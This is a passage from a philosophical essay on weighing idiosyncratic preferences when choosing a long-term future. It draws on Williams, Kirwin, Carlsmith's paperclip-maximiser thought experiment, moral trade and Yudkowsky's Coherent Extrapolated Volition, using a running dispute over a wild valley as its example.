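In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the stakes with rough numbers. They imagine someone with a billionth of all the power in the world. Without convergence, they suppose, the future will achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have by her standards if she had all the power. If she spent her life seeking power and ended up with a hundred times as much, that share might rise to a millionth, a gain of about one part in a million. With broad convergence, they suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and will achieve 10 percent of the possible value if it does. She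 could then gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, since 0.00001 × 0.1 is a millionth. They think a dedicated person could do better than that.

Among other objections, a reader of the original argument said that people who never agree could still get most of what they want through trade, so a world without convergence might be nearly as good for each of them. The reader also objected that our uncertainty here is about how reflection works, not about a chance event like a coin toss, and that it is unclear how decision theory should treat this uncertainty. The proponent accepted the second point. In reply to the first, the proponent admitted that they hadn't properly explored worlds without convergence because they didn't really believe in them.

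The discount also seems to suit some plans better than others. It lowers the value of merely keeping humanity going if what comes afterwards is likely to disappoint you. But work on fair ways to bargain would matter most in a world where people never agree, so discounting that world would lead us to neglect this work.

### Projects that give a life its point

So far, the arguments favour giving personal preferences less weight outside one's own life. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to moral theories that make people discount them everywhere, even in their own lives. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (reprinted in *Moral Luck*, 1981), he argued that most people have projects that give them a reason to go on living. Someone who had to drop such a project whenever an impartial calculation went against it would be giving up what made him care about having a future at all.

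Williams also imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who leaves his family in the hope of creating great art. Kirwin suspects Williams would deny that this Gauguin just lacks time for both family and art, because each life would make him a different person. She thinks his conflict may come from the way our society organises families, and that many women artists have faced it without anyone dramatising their stories. Under better arrangements, raising children and painting might even help each other.

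Williams gives a strong reason for letting the violin maker make violins. The argument is weaker when the project harms other people, as Gauguin's harms his children. It also can't settle what should happen to the valley, because it could support both sides. Protecting wild places may give Ines's life its point, but her neighbour may have spent thirty years designing a town for the same spot.

They can still agree on something more general. If people need projects of their own, both can favour a future with room for very different projects, without wanting each other's to succeed. In the score, that room belongs in S because they share the wish for it, even though they don't share the projects. So someone who set w at 0 could still prefer a varied world to one in which everybody lived alike.

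### A value that only one person sees

Kirwin gives a realist reason not to discount preferences that others do not share. She compares the world of value to a professor's study, where a janitor notices a banana skin in the wrong bin, a botanist recognises a rare orchid on the windowsill, and a detective suspects a crime. Their different histories lead them to notice different things, but everything they see is really there. She thinks parents also see something wonderful in their own children that other people find hard to see. If Ines's childhood on a farm helped her see value in this way, some of the value we counted as I belongs in S, and most people have failed to notice it.

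Suppose a man called Otto says that arranging pebbles in spirals on beaches no one visits is enormously valuable, and nobody else sees the point. On Kirwin's view he could be right, just as an orchid can be present even if only one visitor, a botanist, recognises it. But Kirwin also describes a student who sees small pink elephants dancing among the professor's plants. The student has no special expertise in elephants and needs sleep. Otto may not be able to tell from his own experience whether he is more like the botanist or the student.

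Other people can check, to some extent, whether the value someone sees is real. According to Kirwin, a person who sees real value could in principle point it out to somebody else. A friend who knows what you care about might play you a slow movement by Beethoven, tell you what to listen for, and help you begin to hear the gratitude in it. If Otto spent a summer with ten open-minded people and three of them came to see what he sees, that would be some evidence that he is right, although his charm might have persuaded them instead.

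If none of them did, that would be evidence against him, but not conclusive evidence. Kirwin allows that people can be good at recognising value and bad at describing it. She also thinks that some kinds of appreciation exclude others. For example, she believes opera is valuable but suspects she couldn't learn to appreciate it fully without weakening her socialist commitments. Similarly, Otto's ten companions might have to give up something they can't do without in order to appreciate what he does.

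How much to trust Otto also depends on how often people are sincerely wrong about such things. Suppose one person in a million becomes convinced of a value that isn't there, and one in a hundred million spots a real value that everybody else misses. Eight billion people would then include 8,000 of the first kind and 80 of the second. If we know nothing else about Otto, the chance that he is right is 80/8,080, or about 1 percent. These numbers are made up, but lone mistakes are probably much more common than lone discoveries. A realist who used 0.01 as w would let Otto's spirals affect the choice of a future only when the alternatives were almost exactly tied. Ines is more likely to be right, since many other people who grew up near wild valleys also see value in them.

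Even if Ines does see real value, the future with the wild valley may not be better. Kirwin thinks peanut-butter-cup ice cream, her favourite, is genuinely good, but she doesn't claim that it is better than vanilla. She doubts that every comparison between different kinds of value has an answer. If the comparison between the two futures has none, S + wI is more precise than the values it is meant to measure.

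Her account does give other people some reason to help. She wouldn't enjoy the opera, but she thinks that if she had a ticket, she ought to give it to someone who would enjoy it rather than throw it away. Similarly, the neighbour could have a reason to protect something in the valley that he knows about only from Ines. This goes further than Nagel, who would compare Ines's wish to the climber's.

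Kirwin is more tolerant of some differences in values than others. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy, and Also What Nietzsche Does*, an interview with Richard Marshall, she says that someone who can't hear what is good in classical music is only missing out, but someone who can't see what is good about respecting other people's dignity has gone wrong more seriously, because respecting it may be a demand on everyone.

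### What an altruist owes a paperclip maximiser

Someone who worries about imposing her own tastes might decide to weigh everyone's preferences equally, whatever those preferences are. Carlsmith tests this idea by asking what an altruist owes to Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist.

Carlsmith starts with the attractions of equal weight. Suppose a benefactor could either send him on a luxury cruise or raise the chance that humanity creates a wonderful future by 5 percent, though he wouldn't live to see it. Carlsmith would want the second, and would be angry if the benefactor chose the cruise for the sake of his welfare. In another example, an altruist can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give nine units to Sally alone. Sally and Bob both want Sally to have the nine, even after reflection. If the altruist insists on five each, she chooses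 an outcome that only she prefers.

Giving every preference equal weight looks less attractive in the case of Clippy, an AI that pursues paperclips. Carlsmith would happily make Clippy some paperclips if she were conscious and lay awake hoping for more. He has less sympathy for her if she is only a factory with clever software and no experiences, even though the factory pursues paperclips just as reliably. If all that counts is having a preference, it is hard to see why consciousness should matter.

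If enough Clippies in distant galaxies wanted more paperclips, an altruist who weighed all preferences equally would have to build paperclip factories on Earth instead of saving lives, even if the Clippies would never find out. Or suppose that sadists scattered across the universe all want someone to suffer in a patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If the victim's wish to avoid the suffering has a strength of 1,000 and each sadist's wish has a strength of 1, 1,001 sadists are enough to outweigh the victim. We could refuse to count the sadists' wishes, but then we would be judging which preferences are worth satisfying, which we were trying to avoid by weighing them all equally.

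Carlsmith concludes that altruists can't avoid relying on their own values. He compares them to a Johnny Appleseed who plants apple trees across America regardless of what the farmers would have liked. An altruist offers the kinds of goods she believes in to anyone who wants them, and this works fairly well among humans because most of them want similar things. Carlsmith would still do a lot to help others on their own terms. If a man prayed for somebody to add a tennis ball to a faraway box, Carlsmith would be glad to add it, but he might give up less to do this than to help someone flourish in a more ordinary way. Scanlon takes a similar view of the monument.

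### Moral trade

People can also cooperate without first agreeing on how much each preference should count. In a moral trade, people with different values exchange concessions, and each thinks the world is better as a result. Suppose Ines and her neighbour also disagree about an old mill, which she wants to leave alone and he wants to turn into a theatre.

| | Ines | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Valley stays wild** | 10 | 0 |
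| **Town in the valley** | 0 | 6 |
| **Mill left alone** | 3 | 0 |
| **Mill becomes a theatre** | 0 | 8 |

If they tossed a coin for each decision, she would expect 6.5 points and he would expect 7. If they trade, so that the valley stays wild and the mill becomes a theatre, she gets 10 and he gets 8. Each only has to compare outcomes by their own standards, so the trade avoids the difficulties that arise when extended preferences are used to compare one person with another.

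MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trades like this could be the most likely route to a very good future. For example, a large group with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way, while a small group that wants to maximize total wellbeing takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Some groups could also share resources. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

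Unusual preferences can be an advantage under this rule. A rich collector can buy most of the surviving coins with Julius Caesar's head on them because hardly anyone else wants them as much. People who want nearly the same thing may find less to trade. Two worshippers of rival gods can each gain more from a bargain with an environmentalist than from one with each other, because both want to use the same temple and neither wants a mixture of the two religions. If Ines and her neighbour cared only about the valley, they would have nothing to exchange.

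But people can bargain with threats as well as offers. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays, and the animal lover would then be worse off for caring. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that, on views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A majority might also ban something that only a minority values, leaving the minority nothing to bargain for.

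Trade favours people who already own a lot. A hen has nothing to offer, and a poor man who wants a monument gets one only if he can pay for the stone. So the weight a preference gets in trade depends on how much someone wants the outcome and how much they can give up for it, and neither shows whether the outcome is good.

### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a rule based on agreement for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act only where those wishes agree.

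In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred seems to really want box B. Larger corrections are less certain, and Yudkowsky names three problems with them. A wish has "spread" if nobody can predict what it would become, "muddle" if it conflicts with itself, and "distance" if the corrected wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Ines's view about present and future people has a lot of spread, since it depends on which talk she hears first.

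A preference gets more weight when more people share it and when they hold it strongly and clearly. It gets less when others actively oppose it. Unlike in majority voting, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a mild and muddled preference of 60 percent.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to work out, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, he explains that if reflection could lead to several outcomes, the AI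 should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them.

Critics object that someone would still have to choose among corrections, and that no choice is neutral. One defender replies that few of these choices would affect the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and that people can follow their own tastes in ice cream. The valley is a harder case because it matters less than slavery, but people can't each have their own version of it.

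An AI that followed this rule would help end the painful disease, as nearly everyone wants. It wouldn't give the valley to either side. But keeping options open favours Ines, because people can build a town later, whereas a town would destroy the wild valley for good. She would get what she wants for as long as the disagreement lasted, and her neighbour might wait all his life for the town.

The two rules treat an unusual preference in nearly opposite ways. If people traded, Otto could buy a beach even if everyone else thought his spirals were worthless. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would not actively help him, though it might stop others from doing something he strongly objected to. People could also combine the rules by forbidding irreversible changes that many of them strongly oppose and trading over everything else. That would protect the valley from a hasty decision, but it would also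 give Ines more bargaining power over the mill, because she would keep the valley if the talks failed.
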